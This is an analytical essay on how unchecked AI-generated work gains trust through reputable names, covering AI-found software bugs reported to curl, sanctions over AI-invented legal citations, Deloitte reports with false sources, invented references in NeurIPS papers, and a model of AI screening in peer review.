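An AI company can find flaws faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays outside security firms to check some of its findings before it reports them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives May 2026 figures for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) has later figures that also cover its other models.

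| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Upheld by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write the report for the maintainers. Because the firms do this checking, maintainers waste less time on mistaken reports, though they still have to understand and fix each flaw. Each good report gives maintainers more reason to take the firm's next one seriously.

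The 94.2% covers only the candidates that outside firms reviewed. More than 31,000 others had not had outside review by November, and Echo, the security company that compiled the May figures, thought the firms had probably not received a random sample. If they got the most promising candidates, the rest will contain more mistakes. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, some because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. A maintainer who sees Anthropic's name on a report therefore needs to know whether an outside firm checked it.

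Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the percentage also includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public records, and questions whether the percentage can be right. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it isn't a neutral party. Counting duplicates is fair when measuring the model's accuracy, because they are still real flaws, but a duplicate report is no use to a maintainer who has already fixed the flaw.

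Stenberg has twice compared unchecked findings with his own team's judgement. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl and sent him the results, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg was amused that an AI would confirm its own findings. After several hours, his team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were complaints about behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

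Anthropic later found a high-severity flaw in curl, and partly for that reason curl joined OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. The first batch, in November, contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports how they turned out:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs
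- 1 was so wrong that following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about

So 91% of the findings pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Whether this is a good record depends on whether the maintainer is looking for bugs in general or only for vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. If curl had closed the ordinary bugs as "informative" and the last four findings as "not applicable", the batch would have earned a Signal of 0.33, below the minimum Node.js requires.

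The 11% can't fairly be compared directly with the outside firms' 94.2%. The firms concentrate on more serious flaws across hundreds of projects, whereas people have searched curl's code unusually thoroughly, and curl had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability. Still, Stenberg could infer little from the high-severity find about how useful the next 45 would be. When another 25 arrived in early December, all rated low, curl put them off until after its next release, according to his email of 5 December. He had already suggested that curl might leave the program if the findings stayed this trivial.

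Aisle, a security company that also uses AI, has a better standing with curl. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits it with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl. He describes its findings as accurate and "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Its staff also help with the work their reports create, and have contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. Aisle earned its reputation in the same project that now relies on it. This record is much better evidence that its reports can be trusted than a well-known name, or even a high success rate on other people's software.

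### Asking for a working demonstration

A project can also ask the sender to make the report easier to check. GitHub, the code-hosting site, now requires reports about its own platform to include a *proof of concept*, a working demonstration of the attack. GitHub allows researchers to use AI but expects them to reproduce a finding before submitting it. It will close reports in its published list of ineligible categories as "not applicable", which may lower the sender's Signal score.

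A newcomer who has found a real flaw can meet this requirement as well as a famous researcher can, so it is fairer than screening by reputation. Meeting it also used to show skill and effort, because building a demonstration was one of the hardest parts of a researcher's work. Stenberg says an AI can now build one in "a prompt or two", so a demonstration no longer shows either. A maintainer can still run it to see what happens, and the fake HTTP/3 report shows why somebody has to.

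Running a bug report's demonstration shows whether the program misbehaves, but not whether the misbehaviour matters. Anthropic's 45 findings came with ways to reproduce them, but four-fifths were ordinary bugs. Many of the reports curl receives depend on combinations of options that real programs are unlikely to use. GitHub tries to address this by requiring evidence of what an attacker would gain, but assessing that evidence still takes judgement.

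AI systems have been poor at this judgement. Help Net Security describes 27 flaws that Mythos found and that later received CVE numbers. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after outside scoring and maintainer review. In one case, the attacker would have needed to already have a privileged internal credential. A maintainer who followed Mythos's ratings would have started with several flaws that could wait.

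### Whether to invest in trusted reporters

Maintainers can ignore an ordinary request, but they have traditionally felt obliged to answer a security report quickly and credit its author. Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers owed researchers this in return for providing a rare insight and keeping it secret until there was a fix.

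Valsorda thinks AI has undermined both parts of the exchange. Maintainers can run a model on their own code, so another person's finding is no longer rare. Attackers can run one too, so secrecy protects users less. The hard part now is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't help maintainers much because they would have to check the stranger's judgement too. In his view, without existing trust, reading the security inbox is about as productive as reading a model's raw output.

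William Woodruff, who handles well over a dozen reports a week, replied that a project can ban a careless sender and wait for somebody else to report the same flaw properly. Ignoring a correct report normally loses its whole value, but if another person will send it next week, the project loses only a week. This makes reputation gates less harmful than they used to be, at least for minor flaws that many people's tools can find. If the flaw is severe, attackers may exploit it during that week.

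Juho Forsén, one of the most prolific reporters of security flaws in Go, argued instead that projects should invest more in relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda agreed that this would have been worthwhile in Forsén's case, but doubted that it would succeed often enough to justify the effort. He compared it to training a new contributor who may leave after a month or two.

Both are probably right about different people. Aisle's work for curl shows how much a trusted reporter can contribute, especially one who also writes fixes. But the curl project learned that from a year of results. A maintainer choosing among hundreds of new senders can't know which will still be sending reports next year, so it seems sensible to let relationships develop from good reports instead of favouring certain senders early. Valsorda accepts that reports from highly trusted people, and reports of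 extremely severe flaws, should still get special treatment.

### Code contributions

Projects have a similar problem with *pull requests*, in which outsiders propose changes to the code. In his email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described a steep rise in pull requests written partly with AI. Some were good, but some contributors pasted in long explanations and did not seem to understand the change their tool had made.

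curl responded by allowing each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. This is a better design than arXiv's monthly cap. Someone whose changes are sound can finish two and immediately send two more, while someone who sends poor work has to wait until the maintainers have dealt with it. The limit therefore adjusts to the quality of the work without anybody calculating a reputation score. It does nothing about the total if many new people arrive at once, and they have. By 21 November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record for a single year, and Stenberg was spending more of his time on reviews.

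He thinks this is worth it. Five of the newcomers had already contributed at least ten changes each, which put them among the project's 14 most active authors of the year. Putting minor security problems on the public tracker had given them more to work on. So some of the people who add to the maintainers' load may eventually help reduce it.

Other projects rely on introductions. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal program, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project keep a public list of people it trusts. The project can automatically refuse pull requests from anyone not on the list, and can "denounce" people to block them. In July 2025, readers of Stenberg's blog had suggested similar arrangements for security reports.

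Vouch deals well with throwaway accounts, because a new account has nobody vouching for it. Unlike arXiv's endorsers, who judge strangers for a server they don't run, maintainers will have to review the code of anyone they admit, so they have a good reason to be careful. This is less true when projects use each other's lists, which Vouch also allows, because many projects may then rely on one maintainer's judgement.

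Vouching also makes it harder for newcomers to earn trust through their work. The reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cared most about how a newcomer behaves during a review, but they can't see this if the project closes the newcomer's first pull request unread. The newcomer has to make a good impression some other way, perhaps by helping with other people's bugs first.

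## Legal filings

A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it more formally than a maintainer vouches for a newcomer by adding them to a list. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a motion certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule. Lori Will, one of its judges, wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that lawyers cannot pass this duty to a paralegal, much less to an AI program.

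Lawyers also owe the court a *duty of candour*. They must not knowingly misstate the law, and they must correct a misstatement when they discover it. A judge can fine a lawyer who breaks these rules, or refer them to the bar for discipline, which can include losing their licence. Because these penalties apply to a named person, a suspended lawyer can't start again under a new account, as a careless reporter on HackerOne can.

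Judges therefore have better grounds for relying on names than most recipients do. They also have little time. Confirming that a cited case exists takes a minute or two, but a brief may cite dozens of cases, and somebody has to read each one to check whether it supports the argument. Judges often assume that counsel has done this.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the oldest and most prestigious law firms on Wall Street. On 9 April 2026, it filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan. Its clients were liquidators whom a British Virgin Islands court had put in charge of companies linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. US prosecutors accuse the group's leader of running scam compounds with forced labour. The liquidators asked for powers to protect and trace assets in the United States while the Manhattan court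 considered whether to recognise the foreign proceedings.

Part of the request was *ex parte*, meaning the judge would decide it before hearing from the other side. A judge then depends more than usual on the lawyer's honesty and care, because no opponent has had a chance to object.

The motion contained AI-invented material. According to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, the firm listed about three dozen corrections, some of them clerical. Legal Cheek reports that the opposing lawyers told the court the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. In the firm's letter to the court, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), one correction replaces a quotation about irreparable harm with a plain description of the decision, and changes the citation's volume, page and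 year. Another removes a passage that quoted the Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis", which was what the motion needed.

Sullivan & Cromwell allowed its lawyers to use AI tools only after they completed two training modules, which told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The firm's separate review of citations then missed the invented material, along with other mistakes that people had apparently made.

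Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, did not explain why the second review failed. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) suggests that lawyers edit less strictly when an AI draft already looks finished. That is plausible, but nobody outside the firm knows whether it happened here.

The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Dietderich learned of them on Thursday 16 April, phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank its lawyers and apologise, and wrote to the judge on Saturday. Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected motion, and the judge allowed the liquidators to start gathering information on 22 April. Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026) reports that he recognised the foreign proceedings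 on 11 June. Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove* (2026) lists coverage up to 22 June, none of which mentions a sanction.

The clients still won, and there is no evidence that the firm's name misled the judge, who ruled after the correction. The case is more useful for showing that a judge who trusts Sullivan & Cromwell is trusting a process of drafting and review, and can't see whether anyone followed it for a particular brief.

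### A draft that passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, invented law came closer to affecting a decision. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was handling a disagreement over documents as a special master, someone a court appoints to deal with part of a case. His order, which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) put on its docket, describes how the plaintiff's brief was prepared.

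In one case, two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to write an outline and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and the lawyers there did not ask. They put the research into a ten-page brief, apparently without anyone at either firm checking it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

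Wilner found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked some up to learn more. He could not confirm two of them, so he emailed the lawyers. K&L Gates sent a new version later that day, without those two but with about half a dozen other AI errors. The covering email thanked him for catching mistakes that had been "inadvertently included". He learned that AI was involved only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. He called it "scary" that he had almost put the invented material into a judicial order.

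K&L Gates presumably trusted the outline because it came from co-counsel. The lawyer at Ellis George may have expected the firm that filed the brief to check it. Hardwig's chain of trust is supposed to end with someone who has the evidence, but here nobody had it. Wilner received a brief that neither firm had properly checked, although having two firms behind it might make it look more reliable.

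A spot check would probably have exposed the problem. Someone who picked three of the 27 citations at random and read the cases would have had a 72% chance of finding at least one of the nine faulty ones. Checking only that the three cases existed would have been much quicker, but would have had only a 21% chance of finding at least one of the two that did not exist.

Wilner refused to consider the plaintiff's briefs, denied her the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, most of which covered his own fees for dealing with the problem. He didn't penalize any individual lawyer and left most of them unnamed, because he accepted their apologies and thought that losing the motion would deter others. This was humane, but the client bore part of the loss, and a judge who has one of the unnamed lawyers in court next year may not know what happened.

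### Signing for another lawyer

Many US courts let a lawyer from another state appear only alongside *local counsel*, a member of the court's own bar. Local counsel knows the local rules and gives the judge a familiar person to hold responsible. This resembles an arXiv endorsement, except that local counsel's name is public and their signature carries legal duties.

A Delaware federal ruling of November 2026 raises the question of how far a lawyer's signature shows that a filing has been checked. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them and spared local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it.

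A local lawyer who receives another firm's brief just before a deadline and owns up afterwards is easy to sympathise with. But if late delivery becomes an excuse, an out-of-state firm can benefit from a locally trusted name without any local check, and local counsel has less reason to insist on seeing the draft a day earlier. The lawyer in this case did not escape all consequences, because the finding itself will still hurt him in a small legal community.

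Other judges have been stricter. In a Kansas patent case, one lawyer took responsibility for citations that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Julie Robinson fined him $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the court, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). She also fined two lawyers at another firm on the same side $3,000 each. In Philadelphia, local counsel had used his own credentials to file papers for an outside firm, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026). The judge fined one lawyer $4,000 and ordered that lawyer and local counsel to send the ruling to various interested parties, which may well be worse than the fine because lawyers depend on their reputations.

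The false citations in Philadelphia came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026). Lawyers may check less when a tool has a respected brand, as judges may when a firm has one.

Courts also have to decide whether to hold a firm responsible for its lawyer's conduct, and the Delaware Chancery rule requires them to do so unless there are exceptional circumstances. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Wilmington firm. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he drafted the brief with an AI search tool the firm was testing, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed it without verifying them himself. When the opponents complained, he filed a "corrected" version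 that removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false accounts of what the cases decided.

In November 2026, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but did not sanction the firm, which had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output and had more than 200 employees who had completed training. That is fair if the aim is to punish whoever was at fault. But a policy and training are a poor guide to whether a judge can rely on the firm's next brief, since Sullivan & Cromwell had both too. If firms can usually avoid sanctions this way, they keep the benefit of institutional reputation while individual lawyers are punished for the failures.

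### Government lawyers and judges

American courts presume that public officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence that they haven't. This *presumption of regularity* covers official acts, not citations in a brief. But judges have also tended to give government lawyers some extra trust, because they see the same offices regularly and expect them to care about a fair result as well as a win.

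Rudy Renfer had been a federal prosecutor in North Carolina for 17 years when he defended the Department of Defense against a retired Air Force colonel suing over health insurance. A court found that his brief contained "fabricated quotations and misstatements of case holdings", and that he then made false or misleading statements about how they got there. According to *Court Finds Federal Prosecutor Filed Brief Containing Fabricated Quotes* (2026), the court ordered senior leaders of his office to appear and explain why the office should not share responsibility.

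Renfer lost his job in March 2026. Judge Numbers then reprimanded him, writing that Renfer's reputation was "in tatters" and that his name would be synonymous in that court with a failure of competence and candour (quoted in Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*). The judge imposed no fine, given what Renfer had already lost.

Reputation clearly has force as a punishment here, but it was less useful for prediction, because most of those 17 years came before Renfer could have used a language model to write a brief.

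Judges themselves have issued faulty rulings drafted with AI. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings because of errors. That October, both told Senator Charles Grassley that staff had used AI to draft the rulings and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Earlier that year, a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two apparently non-existent decisions. The husband's lawyer seems to have drafted the order, and the trial judge signed it.

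AI errors in judges' orders are rarer than those in lawyers' filings but can do more harm. The parties have to obey an order, and other lawyers may cite it, whereas a client can ignore a consultancy report with invented sources. Even a lawyer's brief can damage a judge's reputation, because invented cases are often attributed to real judges. Judge Linda Kevins of New York made this point in a January ruling quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

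### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that it had about 90 entries in the spring of 2025 and 1,333 a year later. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 885 US entries (59%) for people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) that involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

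The database does not record firm size, so Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked it up for 114 US cases involving lawyers, up to early October 2025. Some cases involved more than one firm.

| Firm or office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–1,000 lawyers | 9 | 7% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 2% |
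| Government | 2 | 2% |

Large firms may be more reliable, but these figures can't establish it. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, warns that the database does not track all fake citations. A case enters the database only if a lawyer makes an error, somebody notices it, and a court writes about it. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files, or how many errors go unnoticed.

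Suppose small firms file 8,000 briefs and large firms file 2,000, and 1% of the briefs in each group contain invented law. That makes 80 bad briefs from small firms and 20 from large ones. If courts discover half of the first group and a fifth of the second, the database will contain 40 briefs from small firms and 4 from large ones. Small firms will account for 91% of the entries, about the share Pfefferkorn found, even though the two groups are equally careless.

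Errors in briefs from famous firms could come to light less often because judges read those briefs less closely, or because the firms correct errors before a court writes about them. The opposite is also possible, since large firms often face well-paid opponents who read everything. A fair comparison would check every brief in a random sample from famous firms and another from other firms.

### Certificates, links and fines

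Some courts have asked people to certify their use of AI. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, proposed requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text. The court decided against the rule, whose wording appears in eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). Other judges have required certificates from particular people after a violation. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025), for example, applied to one man who was representing himself.

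A general certificate adds little for lawyers, because they already promise by signing a filing that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Somebody who files a brief without checking it can sign a certificate just as carelessly. Dietderich acknowledged in his letter that the Manhattan bankruptcy court already had a local rule on the accuracy of filings, and the errors got through anyway. A certificate is more useful for a self-represented litigant, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. It is also more useful after a first offence, because a false certificate would be easier to punish than carelessness.

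Requiring links or copies is more promising because it makes checking easier. In *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario case from 2025, the judge followed the links in a lawyer's written argument and got error pages or unrelated cases. A clerk could do the same for a whole brief in a few minutes. Links also help a reader search a decision for a quotation. They help much less with false descriptions of real cases, like those that remained after Rollo's correction, because someone still has to read and understand the decision.

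Fines are usually small. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. These figures include penalties and awards of the other side's fees. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each of 27 citations, at $300 an hour, checking the brief costs $1,350. A lawyer who cared only about avoiding a $3,000 fine would check the brief only if the chance of getting caught was above 45%.

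Most lawyers also care a great deal about publicity, angry clients and the bar. About a fifth of the US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the West, suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first corrected the filing. This policy is sensible because it gives lawyers a reason to report errors quickly. One of the more severe cases, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon dispute over a family winery, led to more than $110,000 in penalties and fees after lawyers deleted fake cases but left the claims that depended on them.

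All of this deters people with a professional reputation to lose, but a self-represented litigant has no licence and may never appear in court again. Judges can still deny such a litigant's motion, as the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) did with the man it ordered to certify his AI use, but that works only after somebody has found the false citations.

### What an opponent adds

In court, the other side wants to find mistakes in a submission and usually pays a lawyer to look for them. Journals and software projects mostly lack this advantage. Opponents exposed the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell and *Leiske* cases, and in an Alabama bankruptcy case described in Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025). In Kuhle's terms, the opponent bears much of the cost of the check and the judge gets the benefit. When both sides have competent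 lawyers, the judge has much less need to consider who signed the brief.

Boies Schiller's record in 2026 suggests how much incentives matter in catching AI errors. Before it caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors, its own lawyers had to apologise for AI-invented content in a class action against Amazon. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that a lawyer at another firm on the same side had used AI and Boies Schiller had failed to notice. Two incidents prove little, but finding an opponent's mistake can help win a case, while double-checking a colleague's research mostly adds work and can be awkward.

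Opponents also miss false citations. In the Philadelphia case, the other side pointed out one and the judge found eight. In *Lacey*, the two sides filed their briefs at the same time, so the defence had no chance to respond before Wilner started reading. Looking for errors also costs the opponent's client money. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Awards like this make checking more worthwhile in small cases, if there is an error to find and the offender can pay.

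If both sides file invented authorities, each can still expose the other, and the judge will learn that neither brief is safe to use. It is worse if both used similar AI tools and misread the same real case in the same way, because neither will object and their agreement will look like confirmation. This is Goldman's problem of experts who copy each other, and the judge can discover the error only by reading the case.

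The adversarial check is weakest when a lawyer cites an invented authority and the opponent has no lawyer. A self-represented litigant may not know how to look up a decision, or may lack a subscription to the database that contains it. The federal trial courts in New York City partly address this by requiring lawyers to give these litigants copies of cited decisions that are available only in databases. Suppose an opposing lawyer would catch 80% of invented authorities and the judge would independently catch 30%. Together they would miss 14%. The judge alone would miss 70%, five times as many.

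A judge who has an hour to check filings should start with those that no capable opponent will read before the ruling, regardless of who signed them. The ex parte part of Sullivan & Cromwell's motion would have been among the first to check.

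## How unchecked work borrows a good name

A judge can often count on the other side to look for mistakes in a brief. A government department that buys a report from a consulting firm has no opposing side checking the report, so it depends mostly on the firm to find mistakes. If the firm's staff haven't checked what an AI system wrote, the department may still accept it as checked because the firm's name is on the cover.

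This is *reputation laundering*, which means passing unchecked work through a trusted name so that others accept it as checked. The term suggests fraud, but carelessness is enough. It can happen in four ways:

- A trusted insider submits AI output without checking it.
- A respected journal or conference puts its stamp on work that nobody checked.
- A stranger publishes under someone else's name.
- An account builds a record of small, good contributions and later uses it to get something harmful accepted.

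### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, was working as intended. Deloitte delivered a "statement of assurance" and a final report in mid-2025, but nobody had properly checked its work.

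Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the report's sources did not exist. On 22 August 2025, the department forwarded Deloitte a journalist's enquiry that listed examples. The report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had never written, one of them on five pages. It also gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title. According to Fortune (2025), it contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

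Deloitte told Australia's finance department in early September that staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Completing a citation means supplying missing facts, such as a title or page number, but it sounds like clerical work, which may be why nobody looked closely at the results.

Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, complained that Deloitte had apologised to her department for the errors without mentioning AI. By then Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, roughly a fifth of the price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

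Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review. The firm corrected the citations and the case summary, and said its findings had not changed. They may well be sound, because a technical review of a computer system needn't depend on legal footnotes. But NDTV reports that Rudge pointed out Deloitte had replaced single invented references with several new ones. Finding real sources afterwards can support a claim, but it can't explain why the firm made the claim when its only source did not exist.

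Deloitte had also written a health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The 526-page plan cost nearly C$1.6 million and appeared in May 2025. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that do not exist or appear not to. The plan cited one of these papers to support its claim that paying staff to stay costs less than replacing them. Martha MacLeod, whom the plan named as an author of that paper, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it.

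The false citations in this plan drew on the reputations of both Deloitte and the researchers they named, who really do work on rural nursing. A reader who recognised MacLeod's name would have had more reason to believe the claim.

Both governments turned to Deloitte again after the errors came out. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked for a "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the corrected report. The Canadian province asked the firm to check its own work, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. A government that has just learned that a firm's checks failed should have somebody else check a sample of the new version, even though the firm knows best how it wrote the reports.

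### Invented references in accepted papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, later scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 faulty references from just over 50 of them. One reference credits a paper to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another gives the author as "Firstname Lastname". Some are less clearly AI errors. For example, one omits two of a real paper's authors and adds another person, a mistake a careless writer could make without AI.

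The problem is probably more common than GPTZero's list suggests. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) describes a program that looks up every reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. By its count, about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented or had a badly wrong list of authors. The automated count may include some mistakes, while GPTZero's list contains only confirmed cases and is incomplete. The paper also reports likely cases in award-winning papers.

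Invented references are increasing in other fields too. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the next year's. An analysis by Nature and the company Grounded AI suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid AI-generated references.

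A paper with an invented reference may still have correct results. The reviewers may have spent their time on the experiments and trusted the authors with the references, which made sense when few authors would have invented one. But a conference's acceptance covers the whole paper, and readers can't tell which parts anyone examined. Authors benefit from acceptance whatever the reviewers checked, and doing well at NeurIPS can lead directly to job offers (Fortune, 2026).

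Lack of expert time doesn't fully explain the failure. One scan by Russinovich and colleagues cost about four US cents a paper. At that price, scanning every NeurIPS submission would have cost less than $900, though people would still have had to check the suspicious cases. The Association for Computational Linguistics has since begun to reject papers without review if they contain invented references.

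### A stamp that hides who did the checking

Some publishers are considering automated checks that cover much more than references. In August 2026, Refine, an AI referee that runs technical checks on papers, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie (2026) works out what happens to a journal's stamp of approval if the journal uses such a tool on papers its referees have no time to read.

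In the main example, experts read one paper in four, chosen at random, and always judge it correctly. The journal can reject the rest unread or screen them with a tool that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Every approved paper gets the same stamp, so readers can't tell whether an expert or the tool approved it.

Fourie defines the value of the stamp as the chance that a stamped paper is good minus the chance that an unstamped one is good. If a paper known to be good is worth 1 to its author, this difference is the most the author would pay for the stamp. With 2,000 papers, the numbers are:

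| | 20% good, reject unread | 20% good, screen unread | 60% good, reject unread | 60% good, screen unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good papers stamped | 100 | 325 | 300 | 975 |
| Bad papers stamped | 0 | 240 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance a stamped paper is good | 100% | 57.5% | 100% | 89.0% |
| Chance an unstamped paper is good | 15.8% | 5.2% | 52.9% | 24.9% |
| Value of the stamp | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

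Rejecting unread papers keeps every bad paper out, but it also rejects good papers that nobody read. When 60% of papers are good, more than half of the unstamped papers are good, so lacking a stamp is only a mild warning and having one adds less. The screen approves most of these good papers, which leaves a much weaker group without a stamp. That more than makes up for the bad papers it approves.

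To find where the better policy changes, let *g* be the share of good papers, *h* the chance that a good paper gets the stamp, *l* the chance that a bad one does, and *m* the share of all papers that get it. The value of the stamp is

*g*(1 − *g*)(*h* − *l*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)].

If the journal rejects unread papers, *h* is 0.25 and *l* is 0. If it screens them, *h* is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.8125 and *l* is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. The stamp is equally valuable under both policies when *g* is 0.41. Rejecting unread papers makes it more valuable below that share, and screening them makes it more valuable above it.

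A valuable stamp can still mislead the people who rely on it. In the 20% case with screening, an expert has read only 100 of the 565 stamped papers. If the journal labelled the two groups, readers would know that all 100 expert-approved papers were good and would expect 48% of the screened papers to be good. With a common stamp, they give every paper a 57.5% chance of being good. This overrates the screened papers by about nine points and underrates the expert-approved papers by more than 42.

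Screening works less well once authors have the tool, because they can run it before submitting and fix whatever it flags. In the model, these fixes change the tool's result without improving the research. If fixing is easy enough, every paper that reaches the screen passes. When 20% of papers are good, the journal stamps 1,600 papers, only a quarter of them good, and the value of the stamp falls from 0.52 to 0.25. When 60% are good, the value rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the screen no longer rejects good papers. Rejecting unread papers now gives a more valuable stamp than screening does whenever fewer than half of all papers are good.

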